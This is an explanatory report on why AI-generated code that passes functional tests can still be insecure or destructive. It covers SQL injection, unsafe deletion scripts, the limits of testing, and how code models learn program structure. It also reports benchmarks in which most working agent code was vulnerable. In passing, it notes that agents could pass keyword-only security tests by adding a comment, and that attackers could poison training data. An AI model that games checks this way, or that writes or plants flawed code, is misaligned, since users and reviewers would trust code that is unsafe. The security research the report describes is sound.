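# Can AI-Generated Code That Looks Correct Be Insecure or Destructive?

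## How can code look right and still be unsafe?

AI-generated code is program text that a language model writes, usually in response to a request in plain English. A language model is a system trained on very large collections of text and code to predict what comes next. The first and largest stage of this training is called pretraining. In *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code*, Ji, Jun and colleagues (2024) think that most of the code used in pretraining comes from public repositories such as GitHub, where people and companies store and share programs, though model developers often disclose little about their data.

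When a model is asked to write a function, software first converts the request into tokens, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes as integers that index into the model's vocabulary. The model then produces new tokens one after another, and the software turns them back into text. This procedure doesn't run the code, so the model can produce a tidy, plausible function that has never been executed.

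A coding agent adds that step. It combines a language model with ordinary software that lets it read files, edit them and run commands until a task is finished. Bolin, an engineer at OpenAI, explains that the model in the company's agent, Codex, outputs either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The surrounding software executes the command, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model outputs a final message. One turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a similar cycle for a rival agent, which gathers context, takes action and verifies the results, for instance by running tests.

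An agent's code has often passed some tests before a person sees it. By then, the agent has also changed files on the user's machine, so its output includes those changes as well as text for someone to read and approve.

### What "it works" means

Programmers rely on quite different observations when they say that code works. If it compiles, a translating program has accepted it, which means the grammar is right, the names refer to something and, in many languages, the kinds of data fit together. A program that subtracts where it should add still compiles. If the code runs, the machine got through the instructions on one particular input without crashing.

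A functional test goes further by comparing a program's output for a given input with the result somebody specified in advance. HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, scores language models on whether their code passes such tests. Ji and colleagues note that developers often train models to do well on benchmarks like this but seldom train them for security. Compiling code gives evidence about its form, while running and testing it give evidence only about how it behaves on the inputs somebody tried.

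### A name with an apostrophe

Suppose a shop wants a page where staff can look up a customer by surname. Programs query databases in a language called SQL, and one way to write the lookup is to join the start of the SQL command, whatever surname the user typed, and a closing quotation mark into a single string.

```python
query = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = '" + surname + "'"
cursor.execute(query)
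```

A parameterised query leaves a placeholder in the command and hands over the surname separately.

```python
query = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = %s"
cursor.execute(query, (surname,))
```

Both versions return the same customers for surnames such as Garcia, Chen or Smith. For O'Brien, however, the joined version sends the database `surname = 'O'Brien'`. SQL marks the start and end of text with single quotation marks, so the value ends after the O, the leftover `Brien'` is not valid SQL, and the lookup fails with a syntax error. *Passing parameters to SQL queries*, a manual page for Psycopg, a Python library for the PostgreSQL database, demonstrates the same failure with the name O'Reilly. The parameterised version finds the customer because Psycopg sends the command and the value to the server separately, and the server never treats the value as SQL.

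The error is a symptom of a more serious problem than mishandled Irish surnames. The database is reading input as code, so a character that a user types can change the structure of the command. O'Brien did this by accident and got an error message. Someone who knows SQL can type text that turns the command into a different, valid one, and the database will run it.

This is SQL injection. According to MITRE's *CWE-89*, the standard reference entry on the flaw, it can let an attacker read confidential records, log in as another user without the password, or alter and delete data. The same entry reports that in 2008 a single attack string worked against many different programs and compromised a large number of web servers.

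MITRE points out that stripping apostrophes from the input, the obvious repair, may reduce the risk but would make the program record a name like O'Reilly incorrectly. Marking each special character by hand, so that the database treats it as text, can also help but does not make the program secure. A parameterised query doesn't depend on a list of dangerous characters.

### A path with nothing in it

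No attacker comes into the next example. A script has to clear out a program's folder before reinstalling it. ShellCheck's *SC2115*, a documentation page for a tool that looks for mistakes in such scripts, gives the line like this:

```sh
rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*
```

The command `rm -rf` deletes files and folders, including everything inside them, without asking for confirmation. `STEAMROOT` is a variable that should hold the folder's location. If it holds `/home/ana/steam`, the line empties that folder, as intended. If it holds nothing, the path becomes a slash and an asterisk, which on Linux means everything in the system's root directory. ShellCheck recommends writing `${STEAMROOT:?}` instead, which makes the command fail when the variable is empty or unset.

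The variable's name comes from a real case. In 2015 a Linux user moved the folder of Steam, Valve's game store, to another drive and left a link in the old place. According to Hackaday's *How A Steam Bug Once Deleted All Of Someone’s User Data* (2024), Steam failed to start, crashed and tried to reinstall itself, deleting every file the user owned, including those on an attached backup drive. The line was in a function that ran only when Steam was trying to repair a failed start, so a test of an ordinary start would not have reached it.

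A similar fault hit a supercomputer in December 2021. Kyoto University's *Data loss in storage* (2021) reports that about 77 terabytes were lost, some 34 million files from 14 groups of users, and that four of those groups had no backup. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes the explanation from Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which had pushed the software update. A script deleted log files older than ten days. The company improved the script, renamed a variable for readability, and copied the new version over the old one while the old one was still running. The machine picked up the new text partway through, so variables had no value, and the script deleted research files instead of logs for about 43 hours. A reviewer who read either version on its own might well have found nothing wrong with it.

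### Insecure, destructive, malicious

The shop's lookup is insecure code because it contains a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make a program do what its owner did not intend. It causes harm only if someone finds and uses the flaw, which may happen within the hour or never.

The clean-up script is destructive code that does damage just by running under the wrong conditions. In this report, a destructive action is a command or program step that deletes or damages data or systems and is hard to undo. A coding agent can take one by running a single command, without writing a program.

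Code is malicious when someone meant it to do harm, and the text of the code may not reveal that intent. In *Security*, a paper on the limits of testing, Irvine treats malicious software as one class of unintended function, which can come from error as well as from intent. An insecure query built by joining strings may be identical whether a programmer wrote it by mistake or an attacker planted it, so code can be both malicious and insecure. When a language model writes the code, the intent may belong to the person who asked for harmful software or to someone who tampered with the training data.

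### Why functional tests miss these flaws

A functional test suite checks only a sample of the possible inputs, and usually a tiny one. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. Trying all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. He concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. At a billion multiplications a second, the same job would now take about seven months, but processors now multiply 64-bit numbers, and trying all 2¹²⁸ pairs at that speed would take roughly 10²² years.

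Most software works well enough despite its bugs because ordinary users stay close to the inputs the programmer had in mind. If a program fails on one input in a billion, its users may never find out. But an attacker searches for that input and, after finding it, can use it every time. So a program can be quite dependable when only colleagues use it and unsafe on the open internet, even though its test results are the same.

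Testers also tend to check whether a program does its job and overlook what else it does. In *Testing for Software Security*, Thompson and Whittaker (2002) argue that an ordinary bug is usually something missing or incorrect, whereas a security bug is typically something extra that the program does. Their example, a media player that plays every file flawlessly by writing unencrypted copies to temporary storage, would pass a test of whether the music plays.

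Tests can miss the flaw in the clean-up script in the same way, except that the untested input is a state of the machine. A sensible test would create a folder, set the variable, run the script and check that the folder is empty, and the script would pass. To catch the flaw, the tester has to think of leaving the variable unset and then look for damage outside the folder, preferably on a disposable computer.

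Code can look right and still be unsafe because, as Irvine puts it, functional requirements state what a system will do, while security is a matter of what it will not do. Security therefore has to hold for every input, including any that somebody has deliberately hidden. Irvine imagines a login system that gives full control to anyone who enters one secret eight-character name with one secret eight-character password. A tester would have to rule out about 10³⁸ combinations, which would take a billion machines, each trying ten million a second, some 10¹⁴ years. Seeing the source code may not help either. In the 1960s, a team of authorised attackers told the developers of an operating system that it had hidden something in their product, and the developers could not find it.

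Van Oorschot's *Epilogue* to a computer security textbook gives a more formal version of the argument, which comes from Torabi Dashti and Basin. Functional testing tries to show that a system fails to meet its specification. Security testing must also try to break the assumptions about the system's surroundings, including what an adversary can do, so it is strictly harder. The assumptions in the earlier examples were that surnames contain no quotation marks, in the shop's lookup, and that the variable has a value, in the script. Probably nobody wrote either one down, which is why no test checked them.

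A tester can add O'Brien to the tests, but a better option is a security test, which sends a hostile input to the running program and checks whether the attack works. A well-chosen one would expose the joined query at once, but security tests still sample only the attacks that the tester knows about. Dijkstra saw only one way around this limit, which was to reason from the program's structure instead of treating it as a black box. For example, anyone who knows that a parameterised query sends the command and the surname separately doesn't need to try every surname.

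### CWE classes and CVEs

Two public catalogues supply names for these flaws, and much of the research on generated code relies on them. The Common Weakness Enumeration, or CWE, lists classes of weakness that occur in software and hardware. SQL injection, for example, is CWE-89. A CVE is the public record of one specific vulnerability in one specific product. According to the CVE Program's *About CVE*, each publicly disclosed vulnerability has one record, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same thing. The program leaves the regular assignment of CVE identifiers to organisations it calls numbering authorities. Staff at the US National Vulnerability Database, or NVD, then add a CWE identifier to the record. If the shop sold its lookup page as a product and a researcher reported the flaw, the flaw would get a new CVE under an existing CWE class.

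CWE and CVE counts measure different things. Ji and colleagues stress that CWE entries are weaknesses, which can lead to vulnerabilities if a malicious actor discovers and exploits them. A scanner may flag a joined query as CWE-89 even if the program runs only on one clerk's laptop and no outsider can send it input. Studies that count CWE matches in generated snippets may therefore include flaws that no attacker could reach. CVE counts leave out real flaws, because a flaw gets a record only after someone has found it in a real product and disclosed it. They would also ordinarily leave out a script that wipes a disk by mistake, with no attacker involved.

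Answering the question for AI-generated code first requires measuring how often code from current models does what the user asked but still lets an attack through, and how often agents take destructive actions that nobody wanted. It also requires finding out where the flaws and any planted behaviour come from, and how many get past the tools and people that check a model's code before it is used.

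## How does training on many programming languages teach a model program structure?

During pretraining, the training software adjusts a language model to predict each token in a file from the tokens before it. Nobody gives the model a grammar of Python or Java, but this training can still teach it something about programs, as the Python loop below illustrates. The loop adds up entries that people typed as text and skips any that aren't whole numbers.

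```python
total = 0
for text in entries:
    try:
        total += int(text)
    except ValueError:
        print("skipped", text)
print(total)
```

A Java programmer would write it like this.

```java
int total = 0;
for (String text : entries) {
    try {
        total += Integer.parseInt(text);
    } catch (NumberFormatException e) {
        System.out.println("skipped " + text);
    }
}
System.out.println(total);
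```

### Predicting the next token

The training software cuts a file into tokens and feeds them to the model. At each position, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose it has reached `total += int(` in the Python version, where the real next token is `text`. If the model gives `text` a probability of 0.9, the loss at that position is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The software then slightly changes the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to make `text` more likely at that position. The file already contains the correct next token at every position, so nobody has to label the code, and training can use as much of it as the developer can collect.

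Yin, Gu and Shen (2026), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, write the loss for a whole code sample as a sum.

```
L(s) = − Σ log p(x_t | x_1, ..., x_(t−1)),   for t = 1 to T
```

Here s is the sample, T is its number of tokens, x_t is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model assigned to that token given the tokens before it.

Some code models also train on a variant called fill-in-the-middle. The software removes a passage from a file and the model predicts it from the text on both sides, which suits programmers adding code in the middle of a file. According to *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025), StarCoder2, an open code model, trained this way. Its training data came from The Stack v2, a public dataset of about 900 billion tokens in more than 600 programming languages.

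A model can lower its loss on code like this loop by tracking which blocks are open, which names exist at this point and what the program uses them for, as well as which words tend to follow each other. The `total` in the last line refers to a name that the program introduced before the loop began. In Python, an `except` or a `finally` must follow a `try` block, so a model that tracks the open `try` can predict what comes after the block almost with certainty, however long the block is. In Java, each closing brace must match the most recent open brace.

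Much of this carries over from one language to the other. Both programs set up a variable outside the loop so that it stays in scope afterwards, repeat a block once per entry, and provide a fallback for the step that might fail. The punctuation, type declarations, error names and some of the rules differ. In Python, `text` still exists after the loop and holds the last entry, but in Java it goes out of scope at the closing brace, and any later use of it won't compile. Python's `int` accepts an entry with a space before the number, while Java's `parseInt` rejects it. A Java `int` can't exceed 2,147,483,647, so a larger total wraps round to a negative number without an error, whereas a Python integer grows to fit. A model can therefore carry a loop's structure correctly from one language to another and still get its behaviour wrong.

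The model has to use the same parameters for both files. An efficient way to do this would be to learn one shared representation of "repeat this block and add to a total", with separate parts for each language's syntax. But next-token prediction doesn't require this, and a model could in principle learn each language separately. Training runs that vary the mix of languages give some evidence about which happens.

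### How predictable each language is

*Scaling Laws for Code* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) has the largest set of such runs, with more than 1,000 across Python, Java, JavaScript, TypeScript, C#, Go and Rust. Its summary gives model sizes from 0.2 billion to 14 billion parameters, although the individual experiments it describes run from 0.1 billion to 7 billion.

They first trained models on one language at a time. For each of the seven languages, they used ten model sizes, up to 3.1 billion parameters, and six amounts of data, between 2 billion and 64 billion tokens, for a total of 420 models. They then fitted a scaling law to the results. This formula predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data.

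```
L(N, D) = (N_c / N)^α_N + (D_c / D)^α_D + L_∞
```

L is the average loss on code that the model did not train on, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The fitted constants N_c and D_c set the scale of the first two terms, and the exponents α_N and α_D determine how quickly those terms shrink as the model or the dataset grows. L_∞ is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited data. Some of this loss comes from arbitrary choices that no amount of training can reveal, such as whether a programmer will name a variable `total` or `sum`.

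Yang and colleagues fitted an α_N of about 0.22 and an α_D of about 0.69 for one mixture of all seven languages. With those values, doubling the model's size multiplies the first term by 0.86, and doubling the data multiplies the second by 0.62. This fits their more general finding that code models gain more from extra data than from extra size, though the gain also depends on each term's initial size.

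C# has the lowest irreducible loss, meaning it is the most predictable of the languages, followed by Java and Rust at roughly the same level, then Go, TypeScript, JavaScript and Python. Yang and colleagues attribute this order to strictness. C# has a strict type system and consistent naming conventions, while Python allows many styles and ways to do the same thing. Python also has the largest exponents, so it benefits most from bigger models and more data, while Rust's exponents are notably smaller.

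Lower loss in a language doesn't show that models program better in it, because loss is an average over tokens and a wordy language has many easy ones. In the Java loop, the semicolons, brackets and closing braces are easy to predict from the code before them, so they lower the average without making the difficult choices any easier. A predictable language isn't necessarily safer either, because a flaw that most programmers repeat is also easy to predict.

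### What one language adds to another

In their second experiment, Yang and colleagues trained a model twice on the same 64 billion tokens of one language, for a total of 128 billion. They compared it with a model trained once on those 64 billion tokens and once on 64 billion tokens of a different language. They measured the loss on the first language only. Seven languages give 21 pairs and 7 repeated baselines, so the experiment needed 28 models.

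Two errors in the paper need correcting before its results can be used. Its formula defines the gain as the mixed loss minus the repeated loss, which makes an improvement negative. In the text, a positive gain is an improvement, so the subtraction should be reversed. The headings of the results table are also out of order. As printed, Java's loss is 0.794 on its own and 0.807 with C#, a slight worsening, but in the text the losses are 0.903 and 0.718, an improvement of about a fifth. The losses match the text and the stated percentages if the columns run Python, TypeScript, Rust, Java, Go, JavaScript, C#. The table below uses that order.

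| Target language | Loss after training on it twice | Most helpful partner | Least helpful partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.753 | Java (1.4% lower) | Rust (2.7% higher) |
| Java | 0.903 | C# (20.6% lower) | Python (6.0% lower) |
| JavaScript | 0.542 | Python (5.5% lower) | Go (1.3% lower) |
| TypeScript | 0.535 | Python (4.2% lower) | Rust (1.2% lower) |
| C# | 0.346 | Python (3.8% lower) | Go (1.9% lower) |
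| Go | 0.433 | Python (4.8% lower) | JavaScript (2.7% lower) |
| Rust | 0.395 | JavaScript (4.2% lower) | Go (2.8% lower) |

Six of the seven languages did better when paired with any other language than with a second pass over their own data. The exception was Python, which gained a little from Java and lost about 1% to 3% with each of the others.

Yang and colleagues attribute the gains to similarity between languages, noting that Java and C# share an object-oriented style, similar libraries and common design patterns. The corrected numbers support this explanation less well than the headline result suggests. Java gained 20.6% from C#, but C# gained only 1.9% from Java, even though the similarity is the same in both directions. JavaScript also gained more from Python than from TypeScript, an extension of JavaScript.

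The Java-only baseline is also odd. It had the highest loss of the seven, though Java's irreducible loss is among the lowest, and the other six baselines follow the order of irreducible loss exactly. If something went wrong with the Java data or the Java-only run, every gain in the Java row would be too large. The 20% figure is probably best treated as an upper estimate until someone replicates it.

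Because the baseline was repeated code, the experiment shows that code in another language usually teaches a model more than reading the same code again. It doesn't show that Java plus C# works better than the same amount of new Java. The experiment also had only one model per combination, so Python's small losses could be partly noise.

*Cross-lingual Transfer in Programming Languages* (Baltaji, Pujar and colleagues, 2025) provides some independent support. The researchers took a small pretrained code model, trained copies of it further on labelled examples in one language, and tested them in others. They ran 1,808 experiments with 58 copies, on tasks such as repairing broken code and judging whether a program compiles. Training on another language generally beat no extra training. Java and Go benefited most from other languages, and C++ and Python least. The study used a different kind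 of training and different measures, so it can't confirm the size of Java's gain, but it does support the finding that Java gains a lot and Python little.

A third experiment by Yang and colleagues tests more directly whether models learn structure shared across languages. They trained models on Python programs placed next to their translations into the six other languages, and never paired two non-Python languages directly. These models had a lower loss when translating between unpaired languages, such as Java and Go, than models trained on shuffled code. That would be hard to explain if the models learned each language separately.

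The benefits for writing code were less consistent. On a benchmark that runs functional tests in several languages, pairing raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 14.6% to 32.3% for Java but lowered it from 34.2% to 26.2% for Python. The average over five languages rose by 1.3 percentage points.

### Reading structure out of a model

Losses and test scores show that training on one language affects another, but not what the model has learned, so researchers examine the model's internal computations. As the model processes code, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state. Researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the code from those numbers without changing the model.

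An early target was the syntax tree, the nested structure that a parser builds from a program. In the tree for the Python loop, the `try` statement sits under the `for` statement, and the addition sits under the `try`. *AST-Probe* (Hernández López, Weyssow and colleagues, 2022) examined models whose hidden states had 768 numbers per token. Its probe compressed these to 128 and predicted how the tokens group together and what label each group has, which is enough to rebuild the whole tree.

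For Python, the trees from the best model had an F1 score of 0.75. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted pieces that are correct with the share of real pieces that the probe found. A model with random, untrained layers scored 0.37. For Go, the scores were 0.82 and 0.47. If the probe had been doing the parsing by itself, it should have done about as well on both models.

RoBERTa, which was trained on books and English Wikipedia, still reached 0.68 for Python, so much of the syntax that can be read from a model doesn't depend on training on code. These models were also small, and most had learned to fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next token. Even smaller models may learn less. In *DeepCodeProbe*, Majdinasab, Nikanjam and Khomh (2024) found that compact models built for single jobs, such as finding duplicated code, captured the abstract patterns useful for the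 job but only part of the language's syntax.

Researchers later looked for structure shared across languages in larger models. Yin and colleagues compared hidden states for the same algorithm written in different languages, in Meta's general model Llama-3.1-8B and the code model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The states were most alike in the middle layers, where a simple probe was also least accurate at identifying each token's grammatical role. Yin and colleagues conclude that early layers handle each language's syntax, middle layers represent the algorithm more abstractly, and late layers restore the syntax for output. AST-Probe, by contrast, had found syntax easiest to read in the middle layers. The results don't strictly conflict, because the two studies used different kinds of model and their probes measured different things, but claims about where a model represents syntax shouldn't be taken too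 literally.

In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave CodeLlama, another Meta model, a `for` loop in Java to translate into Rust, and converted the hidden states at each layer into the tokens they most resembled. Rust writes a range of numbers with two dots. Before the dots appeared, the middle layers produced words such as `range`, `interval` and `until`, which come from English and other programming languages and are keywords in neither Java nor Rust. This is a single example, but across 42 translation directions, English words and keywords from several languages regularly appeared in the later middle layers.

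A syntax tree shows how a program is put together, but a programmer also wants to know what each part is for. In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) used eleven variable roles from research on how people learn to program. In the loop at the start of this section, `total` is a gatherer because it accumulates the effect of individual values, and `text` holds the most recent value. The researchers labelled 1.7 million variables in about 127,000 real files in C, C++, JavaScript, Python and Ruby, and trained probes on five models.

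The probes identified variables with a given role with an average precision of 0.90, where chance would be 0.50. Giving the variables neutral names had little effect, so the probes weren't relying only on names like `total`. In a harder test, Vasson and colleagues edited programs so that a variable no longer played its role. The probes scored the original above the edited version 81% to 88% of the time, but they still classed about 70% of the edited variables as having the role. They seem to respond to what a variable does, but also quite heavily to whether the code around it looks typical for that role.

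### Whether the model uses what it contains

A successful probe shows that information is present in a model's hidden states, but the model may not use that information when it writes code. Similarly, an engineer might be able to work out a car's speed from its exhaust temperature, but cooling the exhaust pipe won't slow the car down. To find out what a model uses, researchers have to change something inside it and see whether the output changes in the expected way. They also need a control, such as an equally large random change, because damaging almost any part of a model can make its output worse.

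Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, showed that a model may not use information that a probe can read from its hidden states. They trained tiny models on strings of nested brackets, which have known right answers and pose the same matching problem as Java's braces. A probe could read from the hidden states how deeply nested each position was. But when the researchers deleted the part of the hidden states that held this information, the models closed brackets as accurately as before.

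To match brackets, the models relied on a link that let them look back from a closing bracket to its opening bracket. Blocking that link cut accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link cut it by 1.4. Further tests suggested that depth still helps to set up the link. The models had only two layers, and Sharma and colleagues leave open whether large ones behave the same way.

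Evidence that models use their internal features for variable roles is weak so far. Vasson and colleagues tried to make models write code with a particular role by strengthening the matching feature, and to suppress the role by removing that feature. In the largest of the three models, removal made the role disappear in 131 of 187 cases, but the resulting program passed its tests in only 15 of those. Role changes that left a working program were not clearly more common than with random features. Removing the feature may have eliminated the role only by disrupting the model's writing in general.

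Studies of individual neurons, the small units that make up each layer, give stronger results. Yin and colleagues scored each neuron by how active it was on a language and how much it affected the model's loss. They switched off the 315 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that scored as specific to Go, about 0.02% of the total. The share of Go problems the model solved fell from 34.8% to 4.3%, while its Python score fell only from 46.3% to 44.5%. Switching off 315 random neurons lowered the Go score only to 32.9%. This is good evidence that the model relies on those neurons, at least for Go.

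Languages also share neurons. Switching off the neurons specific to C++ lowered Java's score from 49.4% to 31.7%, and in the same model the Python neurons were nearly as important for JavaScript as for Python. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, however, switching off the Python neurons barely affected JavaScript, so the overlap depends on the model as well as the languages.

Kargaran and colleagues found it hard to isolate neurons for Java and C#, and inferred that these languages share most of their neurons with others. They had selected neurons by how often they were active on each language. When Yin and colleagues tried that method on Llama-3.1-8B, switching off the supposed Java neurons slightly improved the model's Java score. Using their own method, they found 1,008 neurons that, when switched off, lowered the Java score to 27.4% but the C++ score only from 47.6% to 43.3%. Some of the apparent sharing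 may therefore have come from the method Kargaran and colleagues used.

Yin and colleagues also found about 12,000 neurons, 0.9% of the total, that were active for all five languages they studied. With these neurons switched off, the model solved nothing in any language. Switching off the same number of random neurons was also very damaging, leaving scores between 8% and 21%. The shared neurons may represent program structure common to all five languages, but the model may also have scored zero because it could no longer produce any coherent text.

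Even with controls, the answer can depend on seemingly minor technical choices, such as how many components a search may keep. Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, searched for the components that make a code model favour Python syntax over Rust, C# or PHP. The search found a group that beat random groups in 1 of 15 combinations of model and language when it could keep 12 components, and in 6 of 15 when it could keep 40.

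Models trained on many programming languages generally hold information about syntax, algorithms and the purpose of variables, and some parts of these models serve several languages. How much they rely on that information when they write a program is far less certain.

### Likely code and safe code

A model learns all of this structure by lowering its average loss, and the formula for that loss doesn't include whether a program is safe. Suppose that, of every 100 customer lookups like the shop's in the training data, 60 joined the strings and 40 used the safe version, with a placeholder, and that the surrounding code gave no hint of which was coming. The model reaches its lowest average loss, about 0.67, by giving the joined version a probability of 0.6. A model that gave the safe version a probability of 0.99 would have an average loss of about 2.77, and training would push the joined version's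 probability back towards 0.6.

The software that runs the model can make the problem worse. If it always picks the most likely continuation, a habit that appears in 60% of the training data appears in 100% of the output. In practice, hints in the context, such as insecure code elsewhere in the same file, usually change how likely each continuation is.

Real training data contains flaws. Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, traced the nearly 600 million files in The Stack v2 through the public history of open-source projects. They found that 17% of the files had a newer version, and 17% of those newer versions were bug fixes. So for roughly 3% of the files, the dataset held a copy that someone had since repaired. A smaller, cleaned version of the dataset still contained files affected by 6,947 known vulnerabilities (CVEs). The method relies on programmers mentioning a fix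 when they save their changes, and it can't detect a flaw that nobody has noticed. They also found that 58% of the files had never changed since their creation, which they take as a sign that few people use them. Such files may contain many flaws that no one has had reason to look for.

It is harder to establish whether these files cause models to write insecure code. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, treats pretraining data as the root cause and argues that working but insecure code is the easiest kind for a model to produce. *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), a systematic review, found ten papers that link vulnerable training examples to insecure output. In one, GitHub's Copilot reproduced vulnerable patterns more often than the corrected versions. In some of the ten, researchers deliberately added flawed examples to the training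 data, which tests the link more directly and raises the possibility that an attacker could do the same.

*Broken by Default* (2026) used formal verification to look for flaws in generated code. C programs often calculate how much memory to request by multiplying the number of items by the size of each. If the result is too large for its type, it can wrap round, as the Java total did, and the program gets far less memory than it goes on to use. The study found that models consistently left out the check that prevents this, and suggests that they learned to do so from C code on the internet, which overwhelmingly leaves it out too. Explicit instructions to guard against overflow made no measurable difference on these tasks. This would be expected if pretraining had ingrained the habit, but that explanation remains a hypothesis because the study didn't retrain a model on corrected code.

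A program without the check still compiles and returns the right answer for every ordinary size. Pretraining would penalise a model for adding the check where the original programmer hadn't, and a functional test wouldn't reward it for doing so.

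## How often is working generated code insecure?

In 2021, Hammond Pearce and colleagues asked GitHub's Copilot, an early tool that suggests code as a programmer types, to complete programs where security mattered. They checked the code by reading it and by using static analysis, which searches a program's text for flaws without running it. About 40% of the completions were vulnerable, according to the summary of their paper, *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026).

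The study didn't test whether the completions worked, so the 40% is a share of all of them, and a function that does nothing would count as safe. Later studies run both functional and security tests on the same code and report the joint pass rate, the share of tasks where the code passes both. Comparing this with the functional pass rate shows how often working code fails the security tests, which is the figure that matters most to someone who accepts any code that works.

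```
vulnerable share of working code = 1 − (joint pass rate / functional pass rate)
```

If a model's code passes the functional tests on 80% of tasks and passes both the functional and security tests on 20%, three-quarters of its working solutions are vulnerable.

### From snippets to repositories

Copilot's completions were a few lines long, but newer benchmarks require much more code. *BaxBench* (2025), by Mark Vero and colleagues, has 392 tasks in which a model writes the server side of a web application. Security experts wrote attacks that run against the finished application. According to Wu and colleagues, the tests for a program that converts ZIP files check whether an attacker can read a secret, or overwrite and delete files.

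SusVibes, which first appeared later in 2025, instead tested coding agents on existing projects. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, found changes that had repaired a vulnerability in an open-source Python project. For each one, they went back to the version before the repair, removed the whole affected feature and asked an agent to write it again. Across the 186 tasks, the project averaged 236,000 lines of code and the reference solution averaged 175. The title refers to vibe coding, in which people describe the software they want in plain language and barely read the code they get.

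Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, running in the SWE-agent framework, produced the most working code. It passed the functional tests on 57.0% of tasks and both the functional and security tests on 11.8%, so 79% of its working solutions were vulnerable. Across all twelve combinations of model and framework, the share of working solutions that were vulnerable ranged from 59% to 86%.

One of its failures was in Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. The agent had to write the function that checks a password. When an account has no usable password, Django's repaired version does extra work so that the check takes about as long as usual. The agent's version returned at once. It gave the right answer every time, but an attacker who timed the replies could work out which usernames exist.

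### A benchmark of 150 real vulnerabilities

LSCBench, which Wu and colleagues published in October 2026, tests newer agents in seven languages. It has 150 scenarios, each with a real project, a known vulnerability, its fix, and tests. Of these, 115 come from public CVE records. Security experts made the other 35, all in Java, from vulnerabilities in their own companies' code.

Each scenario has three versions of different sizes, making 450 tasks in total. In the smallest, the agent fills in the functions that used to contain the vulnerability. These averaged 155 lines in the original project. In the middle version it rewrites whole files, and in the largest it rebuilds a section of the project that averaged 4,120 lines. The instructions describe what the code has to do and never mention security. The agent can build and run the project and write its own tests, but it has no internet access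 and gets only one attempt. Afterwards, a separate system runs an average of 11 functional tests and 7 security tests that the agent has not seen.

Many of the security tests that came with the CVE scenarios only searched the source code for certain words, so an agent could pass some of them by adding a comment. The experts rewrote them with the help of a coding agent so that each one attacks the running program. They required the original vulnerable code to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, and the repaired code to pass both. They also pasted the repair into the vulnerable code as comments, which changes its text but not its behaviour, and rejected any test suite that this version passed.

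| Model | Functional pass rate | Joint pass rate | Vulnerable share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 91.1% | 25.1% | 72% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol (OpenAI) | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72% |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 89.3% | 22.0% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 87.1% | 21.3% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | 73.6% | 18.0% | 76% |
| Kimi-K3 (Moonshot AI) | 91.3% | 16.4% | 82% |

The last column follows from the counts behind the other two. For GPT-5.6-Sol, the calculation is as follows.

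```
passed the functional tests:   401 of 450   = 89.1%
passed both sets of tests:     111 of 450   = 24.7%
worked but were vulnerable:    401 − 111    = 290
vulnerable share of working:   290 / 401    = 72.3%
```

Someone who accepted every solution that passed its functional tests would therefore have taken a vulnerable one nearly three times out of four.

The top two models are only two tasks apart, 113 against 111, which is too small a gap to rank them. Kimi-K3 wrote working code more often than any other model but had the lowest joint pass rate. DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed far more functional tests than Kimi-K3, but its working code was about as likely to be secure as that of Qwen3.8-Max or GLM-5.3. At least on these tasks, a model's ability to write working code is a poor guide to whether that code will be secure.

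The models also failed on different tasks. At least one of the six produced working, secure code for 198 of the 450 tasks, but all six did so for only 19. Individual models were inconsistent too. Claude Fable 5 avoided the same vulnerability at all three sizes in only 18 of the 150 scenarios, and that was the best result of the six.

### Which flaws the agents avoid

Wu and colleagues sorted the vulnerabilities into eight families and pooled the results of all six models. The agents did best on memory safety, where a program must not read or write outside the memory it has reserved. They wrote working, secure code in 34% of those attempts. The rate was 24% for injection flaws, 24% for handling file paths and uploads, 19% for deserialisation (turning stored data back into live objects), 18% for access control, and 15% for checking whether input is acceptable.

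The agents rarely avoided two families of flaws. They avoided server-side request forgery in 3 of 126 attempts. This flaw lets an outsider make a server fetch something it shouldn't, such as a file from its own disk. They avoided information exposure, which means showing data to people who shouldn't see it, in 1 of 144 attempts.

The results also varied widely within families. Operating system command injection is like the SQL injection in the shop's customer lookup, but the attacker's text reaches the system's command line instead of a database. The agents avoided command injection in 35% of attempts but avoided code injection, where the attacker's text becomes part of the program itself, in only 5%.

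The difference between a safe program and an unsafe one can be small. In one command injection task, the agents had to write a service that connects storage drives by running a system command. Four models passed the command's parts as a list, so the system could not mistake a drive's name for a second command. Claude Fable 5 gave this reason in a comment, though nobody had asked about security. Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3 joined the parts into one string, which allowed command injection, but their programs passed the same functional tests as the other four.

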